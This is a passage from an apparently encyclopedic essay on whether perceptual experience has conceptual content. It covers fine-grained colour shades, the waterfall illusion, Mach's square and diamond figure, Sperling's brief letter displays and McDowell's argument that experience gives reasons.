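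Kelly had considered a similar reply, on which the viewer has one experience of a difference between the chips and no separate experience of each shade. He admits he isn't sure how to answer it. He does note that the difference between two greens may not look like the difference between two others, and that people might be unable to recognise these differences again. But a defender of the reply could then say that the viewer sees only a difference between the differences.

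In 2001, Jérôme Dokic and Elisabeth Pacherie raised another problem, about which samples fall under a demonstrative concept. Suppose three chips form a series in which the first looks just like the second and the second just like the third, but the first and third look different. If "that shade", said of the first chip, covers whatever looks the same as something it already covers, it will cover all three. McDowell avoids this by restricting the concept to samples that look the same as the original. But a concept based on the second chip then covers both the first and third, which the viewer can tell apart. This is awkward for McDowell because his reply to Evans depends on the concept being exactly as fine-grained as the experience.

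### Seeing first and pointing afterwards

Even if "that shade" expresses a concept, the viewer may have to see the shade before being able to point to it. Heck made this objection, now known as the *priority argument*, in 2000. The viewer can think of red27 as "that shade" partly because they experience red27, so the concept cannot be what makes the experience one of red27. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version by Joseph Levine, who wrote in 2010 that "the seeing is prior to the demonstrating", since otherwise people would not know what they were demonstrating.

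Brewer replies that this is the wrong kind of explanation to look for. Having the experience *just is* entertaining a content that contains the concept *that shade*, so the experience does not cause the viewer to have the concept, and neither has to come first. This avoids the circle, but it leaves the question of why the concept refers to red27 rather than to red29. Brewer can answer that it refers to red27 because that is the colour of the chip the viewer is looking at, but he cannot appeal to an experience that already presents red27.

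But this answer requires a colour sample, and a hallucination may not involve one. Heck describes someone who hallucinates a shade that does not exist in nature and that they have never experienced before. The hallucination presents a specific colour, but no sample, present or remembered, fixes what "that shade" refers to.

Bengson, Grube and Korman consider this the most serious threat to conceptualism. They answer it with their distinction between sensory awareness and perceptual experience. The person who hallucinates is aware of the shade even though nothing has it, and this awareness makes the demonstrative concept available. The reply is consistent, because they never claimed that sensory awareness was conceptual. But it means that the person is nonconceptually aware of the exact shade before having any concept of it, which is a large part of what Evans's followers wanted to establish.

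Another difficulty, which Peacocke raises, is that the concept *that shade* contains the general concept *shade*, and it is implausible that a viewer needs the general concept to see red27. One could use a bare "that" instead, as when a listener who lacks the concept *timbre* hears a clarinet and thinks "That's beautiful" of its timbre. But then something has to determine that the listener is thinking of the timbre and not of the pitch or the loudness. Peacocke says it is the way the listener hears the timbre. If demonstrative concepts depend on ways of perceiving, one can't use them to explain what those ways are.

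He also thinks such concepts are in one respect too fine-grained. *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* quotes his observation that "that shade", "that red" and "that scarlet" express three different concepts. Three viewers could each apply a different one to the same chip, and it may still look exactly the same to all of them. A conceptualist who thinks these concepts make up the experience must say that the three experiences differ in content.

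### One colour in sun and shade

Kelly's other main argument concerns *colour constancy*, the tendency of a surface to go on looking the same colour when the light on it changes. A white wall partly in sunlight looks white all over, but the sunny part looks different from the shaded part. If the viewer thinks "that colour" of each part in turn, the concept is the same both times, because the wall has only one colour. So the concept can't explain why the two parts look different. If "that colour" instead refers to each part's momentary look, the viewer has two concepts, and they don't capture the fact that the wall looks uniformly white.

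Peacocke, although a nonconceptualist, thinks that a conceptualist can answer this. The viewer may have one concept of the wall's colour and another of how the light falls on it, so that one part looks white and brightly lit and the other looks white and dimly lit. This seems right but incomplete, because light can fall on a wall in as many slightly different ways as there are shades of red, and few people have words for them. The conceptualist will soon have to say that one part looks "lit like that". The wall example therefore raises the same problem as the paint chips and adds little to it.

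In *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, the most ambitious recent defence of McDowell, Settegast (2023) argues that all of these objections confuse the content of an experience with its sensory character. "Hylomorphism" is Aristotle's doctrine that things consist of matter and form. Settegast holds that concepts make up the content of experience and that sensation is the form in which perceivers receive this content, much as language is the form in which they receive the content of a judgement. A magpie hopping about produces constantly changing colours and sounds, but the viewer sees a magpie throughout. The sensory character of experience is always finer than its content, because many different sensations can carry the same concept.

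On this view, the sunny and shaded parts of the wall differ in sensory character while both have the content *white*. If one person sees a chip as "this olive" and another sees it as "this shade of green", their experiences differ in content but may involve the same sensations. A viewer who has been seeing things only as red can come to see one of them as "this red", forming a new concept and giving the experience a new content in a single act. Before that, the viewer had the sensation but no finer content, so Heck and Levine are wrong to think that the content must come first.

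Settegast thinks such a concept need not outlast the experience. He compares having a concept with being able to dunk a basketball. In one sense only players who do it reliably have the ability, but the first successful dunk must already have had the structure that later ones repeat. Similarly, a first use of "this red" can be a use of a concept even if the person never manages to repeat it. People can also work out that they are thinking of the same shade again, for example by remembering that yesterday's blue was the first sample on the right in the second row.

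This defence has difficulty explaining how an experience can be wrong about an exact shade. Suppose the lighting makes a chip of red27 look just like red29. The viewer's experience seems to be inaccurate. But if the content of the experience is just *red*, and the exact shade belongs only to its sensory character, then the experience is accurate, because the chip is red. To count it as inaccurate, Settegast would have to say that the viewer had already formed a concept of the exact shade. Perhaps viewers do this whenever they attend closely to a colour, but it is hard to believe that they do it for every shade in a meadow. A conceptualist could also deny that the experience is inaccurate. The dispute would then be partly about whether to call the detail that everyone agrees is there "content".

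### Learning a concept of red

Settegast's account of how people form concepts bears on another objection, which applies to ordinary colour words as much as to unnamed shades. Children seem to acquire the concept *red* from seeing red things. Roskies (2004), in *Enzo and Me*, argues that conceptualists can't explain this. If experiencing something as red requires the concept *red*, children must already have the concept to have the experiences they are supposed to learn it from. She concludes that conceptualists must take concepts to be innate, which she considers biologically and psychologically implausible. She thinks experience must instead provide nonconceptual material from which people build their concepts.

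Peacocke gives a similar argument about learning the concept *pyramid* from examples. What the learner sees has to be sufficient reason for calling the object a pyramid, because otherwise *pyramid* would not be a concept that one applies by looking. But the learner's experience cannot already contain the concept, or the lesson would be unnecessary. One possible reply is that someone who has the concepts *triangle*, *side* and *point* might see the pyramid by means of these and put the new concept together from them. Not every concept can be put together from simpler ones, though, and *red* is a good candidate for one that can't.

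The same argument applies to demonstrative concepts. To form a new concept *that shade*, a person has to attend to the shade, and Roskies argues that they can do so only if experience already presents it nonconceptually. If she is right, McDowell's reply to Evans gives McDowell more to explain, because he has to say how the viewer acquired each new demonstrative concept.

Settegast denies that learners need an earlier content to work on. A person who sees various things as blue can begin to see some of them as *this* blue, prompted by the sensory differences among them. This is plausible for a person who already has the concept *blue*. It is harder to see how someone could acquire their first concept this way, because they would have no existing concept to refine.

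The other way out is to accept nativism. Jerry Fodor argued that simple concepts are mostly innate and that experience triggers them instead of teaching them, as a certain sight may trigger a duckling to follow its mother. Dharmakīrti's argument about infants learning words had led him to a comparable view. For colour, the nativist can claim fairly little. A child might be born with concepts of a few basic hues and of being lighter, darker or more like one hue than another, and could combine these in the way that Mandik suggests. Experiments can partly settle whether infants have any such concepts. Nativism is much less attractive if it has to cover every simple property that people can see, hear, smell or taste. In Roskies's example, a novice shares a bottle of 1982 Château Pétrus with an expert. The novice is unlikely to have been born with a concept of that wine's taste.

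Connolly, in *Does Perception Outstrip Our Concepts in Fineness of Grain?*, also argues that perceivers have concepts they did not have to learn from conscious experience. In his view, having a concept of sepia is being able to classify sepia things as sepia, and the visual system does this before the person consciously sees anything. As evidence, he cites people who use information they are not conscious of. One woman, whose brain damage made her neglect the left side of what she saw, said that drawings of two houses were the same, although one had bright red flames on the left. But when asked which house she would rather live in, she reliably chose the one that was not on fire. People with *blindsight*, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, can guess well above chance whether a shape there is an X or an O.

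These cases show that the brain can extract information about colour and shape without consciousness, but not that it sorts every shade into a class of its own, since telling an X from an O is a much coarser task. Even if the visual system classifies red27 as red27, Raffman's viewers can't use the result to recognise the shade a few seconds later. Connolly acknowledges that his standard for having a concept is lower than most philosophers'. If a concept is something a person can use again in reasoning, a classification that stays within the visual system doesn't count as a concept.

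### What follows if the argument succeeds

The arguments about priority and learning seem stronger than the one about re-identification, because they do not depend on how long a concept must last. If any of these arguments succeeds, total conceptualism is false, because people perceive some shades without concepts of them. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* points out that weak conceptualism could still be true, since the viewer may need the concept *red* to see the chip as red. It also does not follow that a creature without concepts could see colours, since the viewer in the example has many concepts.

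Conceptualists have to show that viewers could not see a shade without having a concept for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that finding a concept for every shade would show only that viewers *can* conceptualise everything they see. Kelly similarly argues that even if everybody turned out to remember shades perfectly, it would not follow that someone with a worse memory couldn't see them.

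## The waterfall illusion, the tilted square and a flashed grid of letters

Even if people had a concept for every shade they can see, perception might still represent things differently from belief. Philosophers have argued that it does, citing a still rock that seems to move, a square standing on one corner, and a grid of letters that vanishes before anyone can read it all. These arguments go beyond the state view because they concern the content of perception and its form.

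### A rock that seems both to move and to stay still

In 1834 Robert Addams watched the Falls of Foyers, near Loch Ness, for a few seconds and then looked at the rocks beside them. As McKenna (2020) recounts in *Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls*, the rocks seemed to move upwards about as fast as the water was falling. Psychologists call this illusion the *motion aftereffect*.

The usual explanation is that some neurons in the visual system respond mainly to upward movement and others mainly to downward movement. The two groups are normally in balance when someone looks at a still rock. After someone watches falling water, the downward group responds less, so the upward group dominates and the rock seems to rise. Winawer, Huk and Boroditsky (2010) found that people can produce the aftereffect just by imagining movement.

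The rock seems to rise, but it doesn't seem to get any closer to the top of the cliff. In *The Waterfall Illusion*, Tim Crane (1988) took this to be a contradiction within a single experience, because the rock looks as if it is moving and also as if it is not. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, the conflict is between how the lines look and what the viewer believes about them.

Crane's argument adapts Gottlob Frege's test for distinguishing concepts. F and G are different concepts if someone could rationally judge that a thing is F and that it is not G. For example, a person who knows no chemistry can rationally judge that a puddle is water and that it is not H2O, so *water* and *H2O* are different concepts. Crane extends the test to perception. If someone can experience a thing as F and, at the same time, as not G, then F and G are different perceptual concepts. By this test, a rock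 could look both moving and not moving only if *moving* were a different concept from itself. Since the rock does look that way, Crane concludes that concepts do not make up the content of experience.

Crane considers the reply that the viewer switches rapidly between seeing the rock as moving and seeing it as still, as people do with a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip, but he answers that the illusion doesn't look like that. Another reply is that the experience involves two concepts, perhaps *moving in itself* and *not moving relative to other things*. But a spiral on a record player also seems to move after the turntable stops, and Crane says the spiral's position relative to other objects has nothing to do with the illusion.

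The argument is weakest where it extends the test to perception. The original test concerns what someone could *rationally* judge, so an irrational person might still apply one concept in contradictory ways. Nobody reasons their way to an illusion, so a contradictory experience is neither rational nor irrational. A conceptualist can therefore keep the test for judgements and say that the experience of the rock twice involves the concept *moving*. Crane himself thinks that Frege's constraints belong to judgement and belief. If they don't apply to perception, a perception that breaks them may still contain concepts.

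D. H. Mellor, replying in the same issue of the journal *Analysis*, argued that the illusion requires the concept of motion, since otherwise it is unclear what the contradiction could be. He explained the conflict by arguing that *moving* and *having moved* are different concepts, and that people have a separate perceptual mechanism for each. Someone can see that the hour hand of a clock has moved, for example, without ever having seen it moving. In the illusion, one mechanism inclines the viewer to believe that the rock moves, and the other to believe that it doesn't.

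In *Concepts in Perception* (1988), Crane accepted that there might be two mechanisms but denied that perceptions are inclinations to believe. A reasonable person who learns that a belief is false loses the inclination to hold it, but the rock still looks as if it moves. He also compared the visual system to a thermometer, which can indicate that it is 70 degrees without having the concept of a degree. On his view, concepts become involved when the person forms a belief. The comparison shows that a state can carry information without concepts, but it doesn't show that conscious seeing does so, because a thermometer has no experiences.

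Research on vision supports Mellor's two mechanisms. McKenna describes a patient, L.M., who could see objects in different places but could not see them move. When L.M. poured a drink, the liquid looked frozen "like a glacier". L.M. also reported no aftereffect from a moving spiral.

In the waterfall illusion, the rock may not seem to stay exactly where it was. Snowden (1998), in *Shifts in perceived position following adaptation to visual motion*, found that a stationary pattern that seems to drift also appears slightly out of place. McGraw, Whitaker and colleagues (2002), in *Motion adaptation distorts perceived visual position*, used a test pattern whose stripes ran at right angles to those the viewers had been watching, so that it did not seem to drift. It still appeared displaced by about the same amount.

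*Spatiotopic perceptual maps in humans* (Turi and Burr, 2012) separated the two effects in another way. Seven observers watched drifting stripes for a minute and then, in some conditions, moved their eyes before seeing a test pattern. The illusory drift appeared only if the test fell on the same part of the retina as the original stripes. The displacement also appeared when the test was at the same place on the screen but on a different part of the retina. The displacement remained when the researchers cancelled out the illusory drift.

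The rock seems to climb steadily but to be only slightly displaced, so how it seems to be moving conflicts with where it seems to be. "It is rising" and "it is about where it was a moment ago" cannot both stay true for long, but they do not contradict each other in the way that "it is moving" and "it is not moving" do, and one can describe them without using any concept twice. This fits Mellor's account better than Crane's.

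McKenna doubts that the rock looks as if it moves at all. He thinks viewers notice a distortion in part of their visual field that affects any object within it, near or far. According to the Illusions Index's *Waterfall Illusion*, psychologists only began to describe the illusion as movement without change of place in the 1960s and 1970s. Addams wrote only that the rocks seemed to move upwards. The contradiction may therefore come partly from how later writers described the experience.

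A truly contradictory experience would also be a problem for some nonconceptualists. If the content of an experience is the set of possible worlds in which it is accurate, as Stalnaker holds, then an experience of a rock that both moves and does not move has the empty set as its content. An experience of one of M. C. Escher's impossible staircases would have the same content, though the staircase looks nothing like the rock. Peacocke's account, which describes nonconceptual content in terms of ways the space around a perceiver could be filled, has a similar difficulty.

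### The square that can look like a diamond

Peacocke presented this account in *Scenarios, concepts and perception*, which first appeared in 1992, and in a book of the same year. The content of an experience, on this account, includes a *scenario*. One can specify it in four steps:

1. Choose a point on the perceiver's body as an origin, such as the centre of the chest, and lay three axes through it, for front and back, left and right, and up and down.
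2. For each direction and distance from the origin, say whether there is a surface there and, if so, what its colour, brightness, texture and slant are. This gives one way of filling the space around the perceiver.
3. Since nobody sees with perfect precision, include every way of filling the space that differs from this one by too little for the perceiver to notice.
4. Attach the origin and axes to the perceiver's actual place and orientation at the time. The experience is accurate if the real surroundings match one of the ways included.

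A theorist needs many concepts to describe this content, but the perceiver doesn't, because the content consists of the ways of filling space, not the theorist's description of them. The content also has no units. A person sees a door as a definite distance away, but not as a number of inches or centimetres away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke used such cases in 1986 to argue that purely propositional contents cannot capture what people see.

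However, scenarios do not capture every difference in how things look. The physicist Ernst Mach pointed out that a square standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond. The edges and colours appear in the same places either way, so the scenario is the same.

Peacocke wanted to use experience to explain what it is to have the concepts *square* and *diamond*. A regular diamond has the same shape as a square, and he held that the concepts differ because each applies to things that look a certain way. This explanation would be circular if the difference in looks were just that the viewer applies *square* in one case and *diamond* in the other.

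Peacocke therefore added a second layer, *proto-propositional content*, which attributes properties and relations, such as being straight, parallel or symmetrical about a line, to things. Like a proposition, this content can be true or false of an object, but it contains the property itself rather than a concept of it. When the figure looks like a diamond, the viewer sees its symmetry about the lines joining opposite corners. When it looks like a tilted square, the viewer sees its symmetry about the lines joining the midpoints of opposite sides. A child could see either symmetry without having the concept of symmetry.

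Peacocke thought this layer also helps explain memory. People soon forget the exact arrangement of surfaces in front of them, but they may remember that a shape was symmetrical and later recognise it by its symmetry. If that is right, what someone remembers about a thing can depend on which of its properties stood out, even if they had no concepts for those properties.

Michael Tye, another nonconceptualist, explains Mach's figure without a separate layer. He holds that what an experience is like depends entirely on which properties it represents, so he looks for extra properties that only one experience of the figure represents. For instance, the viewer may see the figure as upright and balanced on a point when it looks like a diamond, and as leaning to one side when it looks like a square. The two accounts are close, since Peacocke's symmetries are also extra properties. They differ mainly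 over whether representing these properties requires a second kind of content.

The figure has both sets of properties the whole time, so both accounts have to explain why an experience represents one set and not the other. A better answer than "an experience represents whatever causes it" is that the visual system selects an axis and represents the shape relative to it, since the same square causes both experiences. In the 1980s, the psychologist Stephen Palmer studied rows of squares standing on their corners. If the row runs diagonally, the figures tend to look like tilted squares, presumably because the row supplies a diagonal axis.

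But it is not obvious that the viewer sees the axis as a property of the figure. Peacocke later wrote of the *way* in which an experience presents a shape, which suits this answer better than a list of properties does. A conceptualist can also accept the axis and say that the choice of axis determines which concept the viewer automatically applies. Mach's figure therefore shows that there is more to an experience than the arrangement of surfaces, but it does not show whether the addition is conceptual.

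### Twelve letters in a twentieth of a second

The grid of letters raises the question of how much an experience contains beyond what the viewer can put into words. In one experiment from the psychologist George Sperling's 1960 paper *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, viewers saw three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds. When he asked them to name as many as possible, they named only about four. Yet they often said they had seen more and had forgotten the rest while naming the first few.

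Sperling compared the problem to a school examination. An examiner can find out roughly how much a student knows by asking about a small part of the course, as long as the student doesn't learn the questions too far in advance. So after the letters disappeared, Sperling played a high, middle or low tone to tell viewers which row to report. On average, they could name about three of the four letters in that row. They didn't know beforehand which row he would ask for, so they must have had about as many letters available from each of the other rows.

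Multiplying the proportion of the row that viewers report correctly by the number of letters in the display gives an estimate of how many letters were available to them. Sperling's viewers scored about 76 per cent when the tone came immediately, so they had about 0.76 × 12, or 9.1, letters available. *Lecturer's Précis*, a summary of the experiment, lists delays of up to a full second between the display and the tone. According to Hanover College, the number of letters available had fallen to roughly the ordinary limit after about half a second.

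In 1967 the psychologist Ulric Neisser named this brief store *iconic memory*. The name suggests that it holds something like a picture, but the scores alone don't show that it does.

Fred Dretske used Sperling's result in 1981 to illustrate a distinction between two ways of coding information. A representation carries the information that a thing is F in *digital* form if it carries no information about the thing beyond what follows from its being F. It carries the information in *analog* form if it also carries something more specific. The sentence "there is coffee in the cup" carries that information in digital form. A photograph carries it in analog form, because it also shows how full the cup is and how dark the coffee is. Dretske thought that perception delivers information in analog form and that applying a concept extracts one piece of it in digital form, as when somebody reads off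 a few of Sperling's letters and loses the rest.

This distinction does not by itself divide perception from belief, because it concerns how specific a representation is relative to a given fact, and the same representation can be analog relative to one fact and digital relative to another. The belief that a chip is scarlet carries the information that it is red in analog form, since being scarlet is more specific than being red. If an experience carries a most specific piece of information about a thing, it carries that information in digital form. Dretske's claim about perception therefore needs the further premise that people extract only part of what they see.

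### Pictures, sentences and the letters nobody reports

In 2007, Fodor drew a stronger conclusion from the experiment. He distinguished *iconic* representations, which work like pictures, from *discursive* ones, which work like sentences. Any piece of a picture of a person is a picture of part of the person, but only certain pieces of a sentence are meaningful. *What Is It Like to Be in a Pure Perceptual State?* (Cermeño-Aínsa, 2024) adds Jake Quilty-Dunn's principle that icons represent several features together. A patch of a painted elephant shows colour, texture and outline at once, whereas "grey" and "wrinkled" are separate words.

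Fodor thought that iconic representations are nonconceptual. A picture has no separate part that stands for a property such as being an elephant, so nothing in it classifies the animal as one. He proposed recognising discursive representations by their *item effects*. Each object added to a list needs another entry, so longer lists need more resources, whereas a picture of a crowd can be as small as a picture of one face. People manage to report about four of Sperling's letters, but the brief store holds many more. Fodor concluded that the store is iconic and that at least some perception is therefore nonconceptual.

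The result shows that the store is large, but it could still hold its contents as a long list. The four-letter limit might come from the system that keeps and reports the letters rather than from their format. Evidence about categories is more direct. When Sperling mixed letters with digits and asked viewers to report only one kind, he found little advantage over asking for the whole display, which suggests that they had not yet classified the items. But in 1980 Philip Merikle found that people can select items from a brief display by category. If so, viewers classify some items before the information fades.

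Ned Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, also argues that experience *overflows* access, a claim he first supported with Sperling's experiment in the 1990s. He distinguishes *phenomenal consciousness*, what it is like to have an experience, from *access consciousness*, the availability of a state for reasoning and report. He thinks that viewers experience the specific shapes of all or nearly all the letters, but that only about four enter the system that makes them available for reasoning and report.

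Block later based an argument on a 2003 experiment by Rogier Landman and colleagues, who showed viewers a circle of eight rectangles. After a blank, the rectangles reappeared and viewers had to say whether one had changed orientation. They could keep track of only about four. But if a cue during the blank pointed to the rectangle that might have changed, they did as well as if they had stored six or seven. The blank lasted longer than Sperling's store does, and Block thinks a detailed experience of the display persists through it.

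Ian Phillips objected in 2011 that the cue may change what people experience. In some illusions, what comes later affects how an earlier moment looks. McKenna describes one in which a green square appears directly below a moving red one. Viewers see the red square as already ahead at that moment, but only if it then goes on moving. Sperling's tone might likewise lead viewers to experience the cued row in detail, and a different tone would have led them to experience another row, so no viewer need ever have experienced all twelve letters in detail. In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues found that drawing attention to where a faint pattern had been, up to 400 milliseconds after it vanished, could make people more likely to see it. This supports Phillips's explanation for short delays, but the explanation is harder to extend to the long blank in Landman's experiment.

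Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett raised a different objection in 2011. They imagined a surgeon who disconnects the brain's colour areas from everything else but leaves them active. The patient says everything looks grey. If experience can exist without access, the patient might still be experiencing colour, and no possible test could show otherwise. They concluded that such experiences lie outside science. Block can answer that scientists often infer what they cannot observe directly, and that the overflow theory explains why viewers say they saw all the letters. But viewers may say this because they saw that there were letters everywhere, not because they saw each letter's shape. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues replaced some of the letters with distorted or rotated ones, and viewers often still reported seeing only ordinary letters.

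The evidence from more recent experiments is mixed. In 2014 Zohar Bronfman and colleagues coloured the letters and told viewers in advance which row to remember. Viewers could also judge how varied the colours in the other rows were, without remembering the letters any less well. Bronfman and colleagues took this as evidence that viewers saw the colours outside the row they were attending to. Emily Ward and colleagues replied in 2016 that people can judge how varied a set of colours is without seeing each colour. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues used virtual reality headsets to remove colour from the edges of a scene while people looked around it. Almost a third failed to notice even when less than 5 per cent of the view was still in colour.

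These results suggest that people often overestimate how much detail they experience, but they can also underestimate it. In 2025 Makaela Nartker, Phillips and colleagues reported that people who said they hadn't noticed an unexpected shape could, as a group, still guess its colour or position better than chance. They may have dimly seen the shape and been cautious about saying so, although unconscious processing could produce the same answers.

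The overflow argument does not by itself show that experience of the unreported letters is free of concepts, because a viewer might classify a letter as an R automatically and forget it before reporting it. Nor does nonconceptualism depend on overflow. If Phillips is right that viewers experience only the cued row in detail, that experience could still be iconic and nonconceptual.

### Block's border between perception and thought

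In his 2023 book, Block argues more broadly that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional, while thought need not be any of these. He distinguishes the content of a representation from its *format*, the structure of what carries the content. Since he thinks perceptions and thoughts can share the same content, he denies that nonconceptual content is a special kind of content. A child and a physicist could then represent the same colour, one in a picture-like way and the other with a concept. This resembles the state view, but Block can also use the difference in format to explain why believing takes concepts and perceiving does not, which is the explanation Bermúdez demands.

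If perception is nonpropositional, it lacks the structure of a statement. Pictures, like Heck's maps, have no negations, and it is hard to see how a picture could show that an animal is either a dog or a fox. If perception has no "not", then Crane's rock cannot strictly look *not moving*. It can only look stationary, just as something can look green without its appearance denying that it is red. The illusion would then involve two incompatible appearances, moving and stationary, but no contradiction.

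Block thinks that people directly see more than colours, edges and textures. In his view, they also see faces as faces, and see causes and approximate numbers, by means of perceptual categories that are not concepts. If he is right, weak conceptualism is false. But people can also recognise some things by sight without having a perceptual category for them. Block can recognise a pipe wrench, for example, but thinks that he does not see it as one.

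Block supports the border between perception and thought with evidence from experiments, including some on adaptation (the process behind the motion aftereffect) and some on infants who discriminate colours. Fodor had earlier separated perception from thought by arguing that the visual system works automatically and without using a person's beliefs. Block thinks that beliefs and expectations often influence perception, but that this doesn't remove the border, because the border depends on format.

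Cermeño-Aínsa is sceptical of any such pure perceptual state. He argues that no one has isolated one through introspection, psychology or brain anatomy, and that people classify things so quickly that little may happen before concepts are involved. But this speed is evidence only of when a category appears, and Block could say that the early categories are perceptual.

E. J. Green and Jake Quilty-Dunn have a more specific objection, based on how people keep track of objects. Psychologists use the term *object file* for a temporary representation that follows one object as it moves and collects information about it. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs published in 1992, letters appeared briefly in two boxes, which then moved. Viewers named a letter faster when it reappeared in the same box. In later experiments, a picture in a box also helped people respond to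 a matching word in that box, so something more abstract than the picture's appearance must have stayed with the object.

The features in an object file also seem to be separable. In 2011 Daryl Fougnie and George Alvarez found that people who forgot an object's colour often still remembered its orientation, and vice versa. If people had stored a small picture, we would expect them to forget both together, because the same patch of the picture would show both. Green and Quilty-Dunn conclude that object files have separate parts, one that picks out the object and others that attribute features to it, much like the subject and predicates of a sentence. Quilty-Dunn infers that perception uses several formats, only some of them iconic.

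Block replies that these experiments test working memory, which belongs to thought, and that perception has its own iconic object representations. This is plausible for Fougnie and Alvarez's experiment, where people answer from memory, but less convincing for the moving boxes, because following an object in view is an ordinary part of seeing it. Even if Green and Quilty-Dunn are right about the format of object files, the files need not contain concepts. A file might have separate parts for an object and its colour that a creature could use only to track that object. Under the Generality Constraint, the part for the colour would be a concept only if the creature could also use it in thoughts about other things.

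## Whether seeing a bird can justify believing it is there

Conceptualists have mostly been answering objections so far. Their main positive argument concerns knowledge. Suppose that two people see a red bird land on a fence. One is a bird watcher and knows at once that it is a cardinal. The other has never heard of cardinals, but knows that there is something red on the fence. If someone asked either of them how they knew, they could answer that they saw it. McDowell thinks that seeing could not be a reason to believe anything unless concepts were already at work in it. His argument has two premises:

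1. Experience gives people reasons for their beliefs about the world.
2. A state can give a thinker a reason for a belief only if it has conceptual content.

If both are true, experience has conceptual content, at least so far as it gives reasons.

### The Myth of the Given

The argument goes back to Kant, who held that knowledge requires both sensibility, which gives people objects, and understanding, which lets them think about those objects using concepts. He wrote that the "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations. Heck quotes Kant's explanation that a representation nobody could think would be impossible, or at least "nothing to me".

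In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. He attacked what he called the *Myth of the Given*, the idea that knowledge rests on bare sensory episodes that support beliefs without drawing on any concepts or other knowledge. A bare sensation of red may cause someone to believe that there is something red on the fence, but a blow to the head may cause the same belief, and neither shows that the belief is true.

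Donald Davidson concluded that only a belief can justify another belief, and that experience merely causes beliefs. McDowell objected that beliefs would then be "spinning in the void", with nothing in the world to constrain them. In *Mind and World* he proposed that people involuntarily use the same concepts in experience as they do in judgement. A person who sees the bird takes in *that there is something red on the fence*, and can then judge exactly that. Heck calls this the "importation" model, because the person brings the content of the experience into thought without first inferring anything about the experience.

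One could reject the argument by denying that experience gives reasons. On a *reliabilist* theory, a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, and experience might just be a stage in such a process. Heck objects that people who say they believe a cup is yellow because of how it looks mean to give their reason, not to report a cause.

Cahen (2010), in *Perception and Nonconceptual Apprehension*, adds an argument from the Müller-Lyer illusion. Cahen thinks that if experience only caused beliefs, people's ability to disbelieve what they see would be mysterious, because reasons cannot overrule a mere cause. But one cause can block another, as when an aspirin stops a headache. Heck's point about what people mean is more persuasive. Many nonconceptualists accept that experience gives reasons but dispute that only conceptual content can do so.

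### Being able to examine a reason

McDowell defends this claim by appealing to what it takes to have a reason. As Gersel, Thybo Jensen and Thaning (2017) reconstruct his argument in *McDowell’s New Conceptualism and the Difference between Chickens, Colours and Cardinals*, a rational person must be able to examine whether a supposed reason is a good one. The person does this by comparing the content of the experience with the content of the judgement, to see whether the first implies the second or makes it likely. Gersel and colleagues call this the *Comparison Model*. The person need not have formed the belief by inference, but must be able to check that there is a good inference to it.

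McDowell grants that nonconceptual contents can imply things. If an experience is accurate only when the grass is green, its accuracy guarantees that the judgement "the grass is green" is true. But he objects that the person having the experience could not see this connection. Peacocke, for example, describes the content of experience as a set of ways of filling the space around the perceiver. A philosopher who knows the theory can work out what follows from such a content, but an ordinary person who sees a bird cannot. A mechanism in the mind that translated the content into concepts would not help, because the person could then examine only the translation.

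Brewer similarly argues that to state a reason, a person must give it as a premise from which something follows, and that for the reason to be their own, they must grasp that premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brewer holds that anyone who has an experience with conceptual content already grasps how that content bears on other contents, and so can appreciate it as a reason. *Perceptual reasons* argues that Brewer's 1999 version of the argument gives too little support for its premises, and that nonconceptualists could accept them without accepting the conclusion.

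One gap in this argument is that stating a reason requires concepts even if the reason contains none. A map may give a traveller a good reason to turn left without containing a sentence about turning left, though the traveller needs words to explain that reason. Brewer could rightly reply that reading a map already requires concepts, but he would still have to show that seeing a bird does too.

### Support from experience without concepts

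In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"* (2000), Heck argued that Evans's view can be developed to avoid McDowell's objections. Heck denies that every state that takes part in reasoning must be conceptual, and holds that a cup's looking yellow can itself be a person's reason for believing that it is yellow. Fodor suspected that this confuses justifying a claim with justifying somebody's making it. Heck answers that Fodor has confused *believing* that the cup looks yellow with its *looking* yellow, and that the look may be the person's reason, though the belief about it is not.

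Byrne also rejects the argument from reasons, although he is a conceptualist. He offers a simpler case for conceptualism instead in *Perception and conceptual content* (2013, first published in 2005). Heck points out that even if McDowell's argument worked, it would threaten only the content view. On the state view, what a child sees before learning the concept *red* could support a belief with the same content once the child has the concept.

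Peacocke holds the content view, so he has to explain how one kind of content can support another. He uses his account of *observational concepts*, which people apply based on how things look. Seeing one symmetry in Mach's figure gives a person reason to judge that the figure is a square, and seeing the other gives reason to judge that it is a regular diamond. Peacocke holds that part of having the concept *square* is being willing to judge that something is square when it looks the first way and one takes one's experience at face value, so a person who has the concept does not need to learn a separate rule that connects it with the look.

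The step from experience to judgement must also lead to the truth. Peacocke thinks philosophers should be able to show that the concept applies whenever the experience is accurate. The person making the judgement need not know how to show this, just as people can reason correctly from "A and B" to "A" without knowing any theory of what "and" means.

This works well for *square* and *red*, but less clearly for *cardinal*, because a good model of a cardinal looks just like one, and someone might have the concept without knowing how cardinals look. Even if Peacocke is right about shapes and colours, the bird watcher's knowledge seems to need further explanation.

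Peacocke also answers McDowell's demand for scrutiny. The person can ask, "Is something's looking *that way* a reason for judging that it's square?" The words "that way" express a concept, but they refer to a way of looking, which need not be a concept, just as "that bird" expresses a concept but refers to a bird. McDowell treats "that way" as expressing a recognitional concept that is part of the experience, which leads back to the dispute over demonstrative concepts. Heck worries instead that if nonconceptual features of experience could affect thought only when people thought *about* them, perception would begin to resemble the old theory on which people are first aware of their own sensations. But Peacocke does not think that people have to reflect on their experience before they judge what is in front of them, though they can if someone questions the judgement.

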